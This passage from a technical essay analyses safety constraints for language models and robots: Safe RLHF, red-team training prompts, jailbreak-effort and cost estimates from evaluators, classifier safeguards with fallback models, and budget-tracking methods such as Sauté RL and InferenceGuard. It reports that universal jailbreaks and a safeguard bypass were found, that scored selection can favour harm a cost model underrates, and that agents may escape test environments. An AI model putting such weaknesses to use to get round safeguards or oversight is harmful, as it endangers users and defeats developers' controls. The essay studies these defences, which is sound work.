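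Of the physical bounds in robotics, limits on resources apply best to language models. An attacker has limited time, money and attempts, just as a gust has limited energy. Engineers can also fit a robot with weak motors so that even its worst movement does little damage. A provider can similarly pass risky requests to a less capable model.

### Adding attacks to the training prompts

Safe RLHF deals with hostile users by adding the researchers' own attacks, known as red-team prompts, to the prompt distribution. Dai and colleagues used no such prompts in round one, 464 in round two and 636 in round three, when they made up 11.5% of the total. If a share $\rho$ of the prompts come from a collection of attacks $\mathcal{A}$ and the rest from $\mathcal{D}$, the constraint becomes

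$$(1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[C]+\rho\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}}[C]\le -d$$

This is still an average, so in round three every attack could have succeeded with a cost of 5 and the model would have met its limit of −3, as long as the other prompts averaged about −4. A separate limit on the attack prompts, with its own multiplier, would stop the other prompts from offsetting successful attacks, although unsuccessful attacks could still offset them.

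Repeating the process moves training somewhat closer to the worst-case objective, because each new set of attacks targets the latest model, but the attackers had only two rounds. Dai and colleagues credit the attacks with making the models less harmful, though their experiments don't include a model trained without the attacks. In their examples, Beaver-v3 refuses attack prompts that worked on earlier versions, which mainly shows that developers can repair known failures.

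Dai and colleagues identify four types of successful attack, three of which exploit the model's tendency to follow instructions. A general fix is difficult because the same tendency makes the model useful.

Pandit and colleagues included attack prompts in the training data for their replacement cost model. They tested the trained language models on 120 attack prompts that were not in the training data. Certifiable Safe-RLHF gave 14 unsafe responses (12%), compared with 98 (82%) for Safe RLHF. They scored the responses with the same cost model they had used to train Certifiable Safe-RLHF, so the gap may be somewhat too large. In a separate test on 40 attack prompts, 15% of Certifiable Safe-RLHF's responses were unsafe.

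Both tests used fixed lists, as did the HarmBench comparison of RAD with Safe RLHF. Nobody adapted the attacks to the finished model. Even without such adaptation, if a user tried ten wordings of one request and each had an independent 12% chance of working, at least one would work about 72% of the time. Pandit and colleagues argue that jailbreaks call for guarantees on each exchange, but their training objective limits an average. They also accept that newer attacks may succeed.

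Certifiable Safe-RLHF's method for choosing answers after training comes closer to a limit on each exchange. The model writes ten responses, and the program subtracts a penalty from the helpfulness score of any response whose cost exceeds the limit. The user sees the response with the highest remaining score. On 80 prompts, a human expert judged 76 of the chosen answers safe for Certifiable Safe-RLHF and 49 for Safe RLHF. The developer gets ten chances to produce a safe answer each time the user tries a prompt. But generating the answers takes about ten times as much computing, and the method can still fail if a prompt reliably produces harmful text that the cost model scores too low.

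### What it takes to break current models

Evaluators of commercial systems increasingly report how much effort an attack requires. This is a better measure for hostile users than a failure rate on a fixed list, because it measures a resource the attacker has to use.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. For some categories of malicious request, though, the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's team of attackers, describes an increase from ten minutes to seven hours, probably referring to the same comparison. Seven hours of expert work is enough to deter a casual user but not a well-organised group.

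AISI's testers may also have advantages that ordinary attackers lack, so an outsider would probably need longer. In one collaboration, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, showed them its safety monitors' reasoning, and let them have some protections switched off.

A universal jailbreak is an attack that works on a whole class of harmful requests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI found one that made the model produce prohibited content for every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI had supplied. A low average failure rate on those queries without the attack would not have revealed the vulnerability.

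In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research organisation FAR.AI (2026) estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each of four models. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58 for all tested domains and $24 for cybersecurity alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

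These estimates suggest a workable permitted set, namely the prompts an attacker can find for a given sum of money. The set is only approximate because the price of finding a prompt depends on the tools and who uses them. For some models, expert attackers found ten times as many universal jailbreaks as FAR.AI's standard method.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures appear to describe the model's own refusals, without the separate systems that check its inputs and outputs. If so, Sol held up surprisingly well in FAR.AI's tests, probably in large part because of those separate systems.

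SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows the two layers more clearly. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, tested an early version of the model with the biological classifiers switched off. On a severe biological-misuse task, the model refused only 2.1% of requests. Every version with full production safeguards refused 100%, so tests of the complete system alone would not have revealed how rarely the early model refused on its own. An attacker who got past the classifiers would have met little resistance. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

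### Separate classifiers for severe harms

Developers build these extra layers mainly for cybersecurity and biology because a single success there could do great damage. In December 2026, UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* reported that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted weakness. These tests measure how much a successful attacker could gain, not how often attacks on the public version succeed.

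A classifier is a smaller AI system that reads requests and responses and blocks those that look dangerous. Developers can retrain it without retraining the main model. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier, trained within about two weeks, blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic still thinks that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

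Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. A damage-based cost can justify such a margin. If answering a harmless request is worth 1 and answering a harmful one does damage $D$, blocking is better when the probability of harm exceeds

$$p^*=\frac{1}{1+D}$$

For an insult with a damage of 1, the threshold is 50%. For a harm with a damage of 10,000, it is about 0.01%, so the classifier should block many requests that are almost certainly innocent. Fable 5 sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. If Opus provides 80% of the value and can't do the harm, a false alarm loses only 0.2 in value, and the threshold falls to about 0.002%.

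False alarms still burden users. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch to Opus. At that rate, almost 50,000 of every million sessions could be interrupted. If 50,000 were interrupted and 100 of those were malicious, 99.8% of the interruptions would affect users who had done nothing wrong.

*The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post by paddo (2026), examines Anthropic's results for the next version, Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Mythos 5.1 but stronger safeguards, which lowered its score on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench by 5.1 points, on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. OpenAI likewise warns that Astra's checks may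 slow or stop legitimate work.

The amount of extra computing depends on the classifier's design. A classifier that reads every exchange and needs a tenth of the main model's computing adds about 10%. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activations, which the model computes anyway, so they probably add less. Neither company's announcement gives a figure.

In practice, these systems effectively set a different limit for each severity. Davies reports that breaking one model took about five hours for a narrow category of biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harms. The limit can also depend on the user, and it is easier to specify which organisations may use a system than which prompts they may enter. OpenAI's model refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers high-risk. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude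 Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the opposite adjustment, in which approved organisations can use Mythos, the same model as Fable but without its strong cyber and biology safeguards.

But developers set the classifiers' thresholds on scores for individual exchanges. They don't publish a maximum rate of successful attacks or amount of damage, so the limits remain partly implicit.

Anthropic and its partners are drafting a severity scale that could help. It rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily people can find the technique. Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion because it got past the safeguards but gave the user little that was new. Anthropic's tests showed that many less capable models could find the same software flaws, and that every model tested could reproduce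 the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

Sending blocked requests to a weaker model can also limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Paddo notes that every successful break in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model.

### Harm from ordinary use

Hostile users are probably a small minority, and most of a chatbot's total harm may come from people who aren't trying to break anything. The expected damage from $N$ responses is

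$$N\bigl[(1-h)\,a+h\,s\,D\bigr]$$

where $a$ is the average damage of an ordinary response, $h$ is the share of requests that are hostile, $s$ is the share of hostile requests that succeed, and $D$ is the damage that each success does. Take a service with 100 million responses a day and an average ordinary damage of 0.0001, which adds up to 10,000 a day. If one request in 100,000 is hostile and 1% of those succeed, there are ten successful attacks a day. At a damage of 100 each they add 1,000, so ordinary use does ten times as much harm. At a damage of a million each they add 10 million, and ordinary use hardly matters. A reasonable policy therefore depends on which harms the model is capable of assisting.

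Averages are still informative for ordinary harms. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt used on its website. People in such conversations are rarely trying to defeat a safeguard, so a sample of realistic conversations can show how the model will treat them. It can also show whether a change has helped, because these users won't respond by searching for a new weakness.

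However, the average should be taken over the relevant conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 concerns self-harm, and the failure rate in those conversations rises from 1% to 5%, the overall failure rate rises by only 0.004 percentage points. A separate average for self-harm conversations would show the fivefold increase.

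## Cost budgets tracked during generation, conversations and tasks

A long conversation about self-harm can go badly even if no single reply looks alarming. Safe RLHF can't represent this, because its cost model scores one finished answer at a time and training treats the whole answer as a single action. A robot's cost builds up step by step, so its controller can change its behavior before the episode ends. Researchers have tried to do something similar for language models with a cost budget that a program updates as the text or task proceeds.

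### What one score per answer leaves out

A score computed after the last token can't stop an answer partway through, so if a 200-word answer becomes dangerous at word 80, the model still writes the other 120 words. A provider can check the finished answer before showing it, but many chatbots display text as the model writes it. Scoring only at the end also makes training less precise, because the score doesn't identify the sentence that caused the harm.

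A user can also assemble harmful instructions from several answers. One question is about an ingredient, another about equipment and a third about timing, and each answer by itself would pass a per-response limit. To catch this, the cost has to depend on the conversation so far. Let $H(h_t)$ be the harm of everything the user has received by turn $t$, and charge each answer for what it adds:

$$c_t=H(h_t)-H(h_{t-1})$$

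If $H$ is the harm of the conversation so far, each answer's cost is the amount it adds to $H$. If $H$ is 0 after two answers and 8 after the third, the third answer has a cost of 8, even though it would have scored 0 on its own. The costs add up to the harm of the whole conversation. This method requires a cost model that can judge whole conversations, and a user can still get around the budget by starting a new conversation.

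Adding up separate scores for each answer would be easier, but it wouldn't catch the three questions, and small errors would accumulate. If the cost model gives every harmless answer a cost of 0.05, a budget of 1 runs out after 20 harmless answers.

The third problem concerns agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. If an agent deletes a customer's only copy of a file in step 3, a bad score at step 20 may improve the next version of the agent, but it doesn't restore the file. *LCO* (2026), which applies constrained optimisation to agents, has a judge read the whole record of a task. The judge's instructions for system operations prioritise avoiding harmful or irreversible changes. The judge also counts failed or blocked attempts, which is sensible because the same attempt might succeed next time.

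### Sauté RL

An ordinary safe policy doesn't know how much cost it has already run up. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, fix this by adding the remaining budget to the state, a technique called state augmentation. The budget $z$ starts at the threshold $d$, and each step's safety cost $l$ reduces it:

$$z_0=d,\qquad z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-l(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma_l}$$

The experiments used a discount factor $\gamma_l$ of 1, so the tracked budget was the amount remaining. The method also changes the objective. While $z$ is at least zero, the robot incurs its ordinary task cost (lower is better). Once $z$ is negative, every step incurs a large penalty $n$ instead.

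A delivery robot that is allowed two collisions per run can reasonably take a shortcut past a table while it has both left, but it should go the long way round once it has used them. A policy whose only input is the robot's position has to behave the same way in both cases. A limit on the average number of collisions can also allow a run with six, while Sauté RL penalises that run from the third collision onwards.

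With an infinite penalty for exceeding the budget, any policy with a finite expected cost must stay within budget with probability one, since even a tiny chance of exceeding it would make the expected cost infinite. Real training needs a finite penalty, which in one experiment was 200 per step, compared with ordinary task costs between 0 and 1. A manoeuvre with a 1% chance of exceeding the budget ten steps before the end then has an expected penalty of about 20, more than it could save in task costs over those ten steps. If the chance is 0.01%, the expected penalty is only 0.2, and the risk may be worth taking because the practical method still minimises an average cost.

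Sootla and colleagues implemented the idea as a wrapper around the simulated environment, which lets it work with almost any learning algorithm. They tested each policy on 100 runs for each of five training seeds. On a pendulum task with a budget of 30, no Sauté RL run exceeded the budget, while some runs with CPO and the Lagrange multiplier methods did. By the rule of three, 500 runs without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to 0.6%.

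Experiments on a double pendulum showed most clearly how a method can meet a limit on average while many of its runs break it. The methods with average limits learned to pursue the task from some starting positions and to stay safe from others. This is safety compensation across starting positions instead of across prompts.

On this task, removing the penalty made the robot behave much like one with no safety limit. When the remaining budget was removed from its state instead, the robot became overcautious, left much of the budget unused and did the task worse. Raising the penalty to about 100 reduced budget violations, but some returned at 10,000 and above, probably because such large values made training unstable. In the harder Safety Gym environment, a few runs still exceeded the budget.

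The method also lets an operator change the budget after training. Policies trained with a budget of 60 worked reasonably well at 40 and 80, and those trained on random budgets between 5 and 100 did even better. But the budget has to suit the harm. Even if nearly every run stays within a limit of 20, each run can still cause 20 units of harm, which is acceptable for scuffs but not for injuries.

### InferenceGuard

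In February 2025, a team that included some of the researchers behind Sauté RL applied the same idea to text. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, introduce InferenceGuard, which leaves the language model unchanged and searches for a good answer within a cost budget. For each partial answer, the program stores the prompt, the text so far and the remaining budget, which starts at 10. In the main experiments the search went as follows:

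1. The language model writes 128 possible continuations, each 32 tokens long.
2. Safe RLHF's cost model scores them, and the program subtracts the costs from each continuation's budget.
3. Continuations that have used up their budget get a large penalty. The program ranks the rest by helpfulness.
4. If no continuation is within budget, the program samples a second batch and blocks the tokens that failed candidates used at the same positions.
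5. The program keeps the best 32 and extends them in the same way, up to 128 tokens.

One version adds a critic, a network with 0.7 billion parameters that uses the language model's internal state to predict whether the finished answer will stay within budget and how helpful it will be. Safe RLHF has no such warning partway through an answer. With the critic, the method can drop a continuation that is harmless so far because it is predicted to exceed the budget later.

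If the second batch also contains nothing within budget, the search continues with the best candidates it has. InferenceGuard can therefore return an answer that it scored as over budget. A developer could easily make it return a fixed refusal instead.

### What "almost surely" assumes

The theorem behind the title has the same form as the one for Sauté RL and also applies to the best policy under an infinite penalty. A search over 128 candidates with a finite penalty may not find that policy. More importantly, "safe" in the theorem means only that the total cost assigned by the cost model stays within the budget, so a poison recipe counts as safe if the cost model gives it a cost of zero.

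The derivation also assumes that costs are never negative. Ji and colleagues call this natural for language models, but Safe RLHF's cost model gives negative scores to safe text, and many of the average costs in their results are negative. Either the program counts negative scores as zero when it updates the budget, or negative scores replenish the budget. In the second case, a passage scored −8 would offset much of a later passage scored 15, and the answer would pass with a total of 7.

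InferenceGuard also applies Safe RLHF's cost model to partial answers, although the model was trained on complete ones. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* gives the same mismatch as one reason why a method that scores partial answers with an ordinary reward model performs badly.

### InferenceGuard's results

The experiments used prompts from the Safe RLHF project and two of its language models. Beam search is an older method that also keeps the best of several continuations. Here one version subtracts a fixed penalty for cost, and the other tracks a budget:

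| Method | Alpaca-7B within budget | Alpaca-7B reward | Beaver-v3 within budget | Beaver-v3 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 29.47% | 6.15 | 75.89% | 5.83 |
| Beam search, fixed penalty | 50.19% | 6.58 | 87.35% | 8.63 |
| Beam search, tracked budget | 58.89% | 8.29 | 97.36% | 10.31 |
| InferenceGuard | 88.14% | 7.08 | 99.7% | 10.26 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.04% | 6.81 | 100% | 10.27 |

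Tracking the budget improved beam search on both safety and helpfulness. This is good evidence for the idea, though the fixed penalty's weight of 5 had not been matched to a safety limit. On Alpaca-7B, the larger gain came from moving from budgeted beam search to InferenceGuard, which adds the second batch with blocked tokens. The critic added only about 3 points. Much of InferenceGuard's success on this less safe model therefore seems to come from better search.

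Even with the critic, about 9% of Alpaca-7B's answers were over budget, so the practical method falls well short of the theorem. The 100% for Beaver-v3 is also less convincing because the same cost model guided the search and judged the result. Choosing among 128 candidates favours answers whose harm the cost model underestimates, and this test can't detect that. An independent judge would have been much more informative. Ji and colleagues also leave jailbreaks to future work.

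On older graphics cards, the search increased the average time per answer from 1.1 to 71 seconds for Alpaca-7B and from 1.2 to 39 seconds for Beaver-v3.

### An average limit at generation time

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* introduced LARA in July 2026. LARA also leaves the language model unchanged, but it keeps Safe RLHF's limit on average cost. It finds a single weight $\lambda$ before deployment and then ranks candidate answers by $r-\lambda c$, without tracking a running budget.

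To find the weight $\lambda$, LARA samples several answers to each of a small set of prompts and scores them. For any $\lambda$, it can estimate the best policy's average cost by counting answers with a high $r-\lambda c$ more heavily. This average never rises as $\lambda$ increases, so LARA can use a binary search, trying a larger $\lambda$ if the average is above the limit and a smaller one otherwise. For Llama-3.2-3B, the search settled on 0.6. Answers that never appear in the sample don't affect $\lambda$, so the search can miss rare harms, just as training can.

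When LARA ranked complete answers, the calculated weight satisfied the limit, while smaller weights broke it and larger ones made answers less helpful than necessary. Calculating the weight is a real improvement on guessing it. However, the theory is exact only for complete answers. Choosing one token at a time correctly would require considering every way the answer could continue, which is impossible in practice. Methods that choose token by token can still use LARA's weight, but only as a reasonable guess.

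LARA and InferenceGuard treat a harmful answer with a high reward differently. Suppose a harmful answer has a reward of 9 and a cost of 11, and a safe one has a reward of 1 and a cost of −2. At $\lambda=0.6$, LARA scores them 2.4 and 2.2 and chooses the harmful one. InferenceGuard with a budget of 10 would exclude the harmful answer however helpful it was.

On 1,024 test prompts, Safe RLHF's retrained model had the best overall balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. LARA's choice among complete answers came closest among the methods without retraining. Changing $\lambda$ made little difference when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The paper attributes this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned scores. That may be right, but it is also possible that some reductions in learned cost don't correspond to a reduction in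 harm that anybody else would notice.

### Filters that override a robot's actions

Roboticists often add a safety filter between the policy and the motors. The filter checks each proposed action before the robot carries it out, and replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, usually the closest available. Suppose a robot moving at speed $v$ can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It needs $v^2/4$ metres to stop, so when it is 0.09 metres from a wall, the highest safe speed is 0.6 metres per second. If the policy outputs a speed of 1 metre per second, the filter reduces it to 0.6.

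*VLSA* (2025) adds a safety filter to a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *VLSA* argues that constraints applied only in training remain soft, because the robot's behaviour still depends on a network's probabilities. The filter enforces the limit on each action directly, as long as its measurements and its model of the robot are accurate.

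The classifiers that block dangerous requests to chatbots do a similar job without anything as reliable as the braking formula. The closest equivalent to braking is a refusal. A chatbot can nearly always refuse to give a single answer, but when an agent is halfway through moving a database, stopping may do more damage than any other option.

*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a robot's movement can be acceptable in itself and yet leave no safe way to finish the task. The paper's method therefore ranks movements by how likely they are to lead to safe completion. Across six simulated settings, it lowered average cost by 1.9% to 57.5%, with little change in the robot's success rate. In one search for an apple, the original policy failed at a cost of 23, a more cautious method gave up at a cost of 3, and the new method reached the apple at a cost of 11. Whether reaching the apple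 at 11 was better than giving up at 3 depends on what the robot bumped into.

### SafeVLA

The Peking University group has also brought its method back to robotics. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start with a limit on the cost of every run, then replace it with a limit on the average cost because they consider the strict version infeasible for reinforcement learning. Several of them had worked on Safe RLHF, which made the same substitution. The costs in *SafeVLA* are much more concrete than those in Safe RLHF. At each step, the simulator adds 1 to the cost if the robot hits something that could damage it. It also adds 1 if the robot disturbs an unrelated object, or 2 if it disturbs several.

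Zhang and colleagues compared SafeVLA with FLaRe, a method that trains the same kind of robot model only to succeed at its task. When the robot had to find an object, the average number of damaging collision steps fell from 12.0 with FLaRe to 1.7 with SafeVLA, and success rose from 82.2% to 86.5%. When it also had to pick the object up, collision steps fell from 41.4 to 7.9 and success rose from 60.5% to 63.7%. Over all tasks, they report an 83.58% reduction in cost.

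An average limit worked as intended here. They set it at 10%, 20% or 50% of FLaRe's cost on the first task:

| Limit on average cost | Measured average cost | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 1.24 | 1.16 | 82.2% |
| 2.47 | 1.85 | 86.5% |
| 6.18 | 5.91 | 86.8% |

The measured cost stayed below the limit each time, and a designer can see how much performance a stricter limit gives up. Relaxing the limit from 2.47 to 6.18 barely improved performance. A designer can't use Safe RLHF's threshold this way, because a 3-point difference on its learned scale has no comparable meaning.

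Zhang and colleagues also say that SafeVLA eliminated runs with a total cost above 10, and that its worst run had 1/35 the total cost of FLaRe's worst run. The first claim can hardly be true of the task of finding and picking up an object, where the average cost was already close to 9. It also covers only the test runs. As *Physical AI* (2026) notes, methods that keep the average cost within a budget don't guarantee safety on each run.

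### Training on whether safety is still possible

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, object to SafeVLA's average for this reason. Their method trains a critic to estimate the worst moment still to come, assuming that the robot acts as safely as it can:

$$V(s)=\max_\pi\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \gamma^t\,\ell(s_t)$$

The margin $\ell$ is positive in a safe state and negative in an unsafe one. If the margins on the safest available path are 0.5, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.6, the average is 0.25, but the undiscounted minimum is −0.2, so the robot can no longer avoid a violation. Where the critic predicts that safety is still possible, training optimizes only for the task; elsewhere, it optimizes only for recovery.

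In five simulated environments, ShieldVLA had a lower average cost than SafeVLA and succeeded more often without any violation. The abstract reports a 57% reduction in cost, but the reductions in the main table average about 48% across the five environments. Cost fell only slightly on SafeVLA's own navigation task, from 1.82 to 1.44. It fell from 13.4 to 3.5 on a task where a robot arm had to reach past an obstacle.

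Another experiment kept the same critic but used it as an ordinary penalty on every step. Cost rose only slightly, from 6.9 to 7.8, while success fell from 54% to 33%. So separating the two goals seems to help mainly by letting the robot be less cautious where it is safe. The method does not enforce a strict limit, since violations remained in every environment and the strength of the recovery training still depends on average cost per run.

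ShieldVLA gets its margins from another AI model, which uses camera images to rate things like the distance to the nearest obstacle. A robot without a simulator to count its collisions therefore has some of the same measurement problems as Safe RLHF. One difference is that people can check whether the robot hit anything.

### Budgets for agents that use tools

For agents that run code, many costs are concrete and sequential again. A program can count deleted files, unauthorised logins or money spent. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) combines such a running budget with a tail measure. Before each step, its method estimates the tail risk and compares it with the remaining budget. If the estimate is 3 and only 2 remains, the method rejects the step, restores the previous state, blocks that action and prompts the agent for another.

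This resembles a robot's safety filter, and it works for irreversible actions, such as sending an email, as long as the check comes before execution. The estimate also has to be accurate for steps whose consequences may be rare, and keeping a running budget doesn't make those steps easier to estimate.

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trains agents that receive an update after every turn on their remaining tokens, tool calls or steps, and concludes that a strict budget still needs a cutoff. A strict budget for harm surely needs one too, because a program can't measure harm as exactly as it can count tool calls.

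*Safety as a Budget* (2026) studies training under a safety budget for models that read images and text. It uses GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides by the spread of the scores. If the answers in a group differ only in cost $c$, their scores differ only by $\lambda c$, where $\lambda$ is the multiplier on cost. Dividing by the spread then cancels $\lambda$, so raising it doesn't change the training.

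The other problem was a biased scorer. Suppose the limit is 6% harmful answers and the true rate is 8%. A scorer that underestimates the rate by 3 points gives 5%, so the multiplier falls when it should rise. The paper's solution is to correct the scorer using a few hundred human-labelled answers and keep the multiplier outside the step that cancels it. Harmful answers on new prompts fell from 8.9% under ordinary GRPO to 4.8%. That is a useful gain for so little labelling, but the model only gave single answers and did not carry out tasks.

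### Harm during training

Robots can hurt people while they are still learning, so violations during training are a serious problem in robotics, and CPO is designed to meet its limit at every update. Sauté RL doesn't solve this problem, as Sootla and colleagues acknowledge, because a robot has to exceed its budget to learn that doing so is bad. The usual solution is to train in simulation. *SafeDojo* (2026) extends this approach by training robot policies inside a world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot's camera would show after each action.

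Safe RLHF has little need to keep the average cost within its limit throughout training, as long as the finished model is safe. The language model may write thousands of dangerous answers while it trains, but they go to a reward model and a cost model, not to users. The main people at risk are the crowdworkers who read some of them. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) likewise describes the physical consequences of unsafe exploration as different in kind from those of generating text.

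Tools make this difference much smaller, because an agent that can run code and reach the internet during training can damage a real computer system before anyone has scored its actions.

A low average escape rate gives little protection when many agents run at once. If each of 1,000 agents independently has a 0.1% chance of getting out of its test environment, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. Like a learning robot, an agent with network access therefore needs a physical or technical barrier that applies to every action during training and testing, whatever the average cost.
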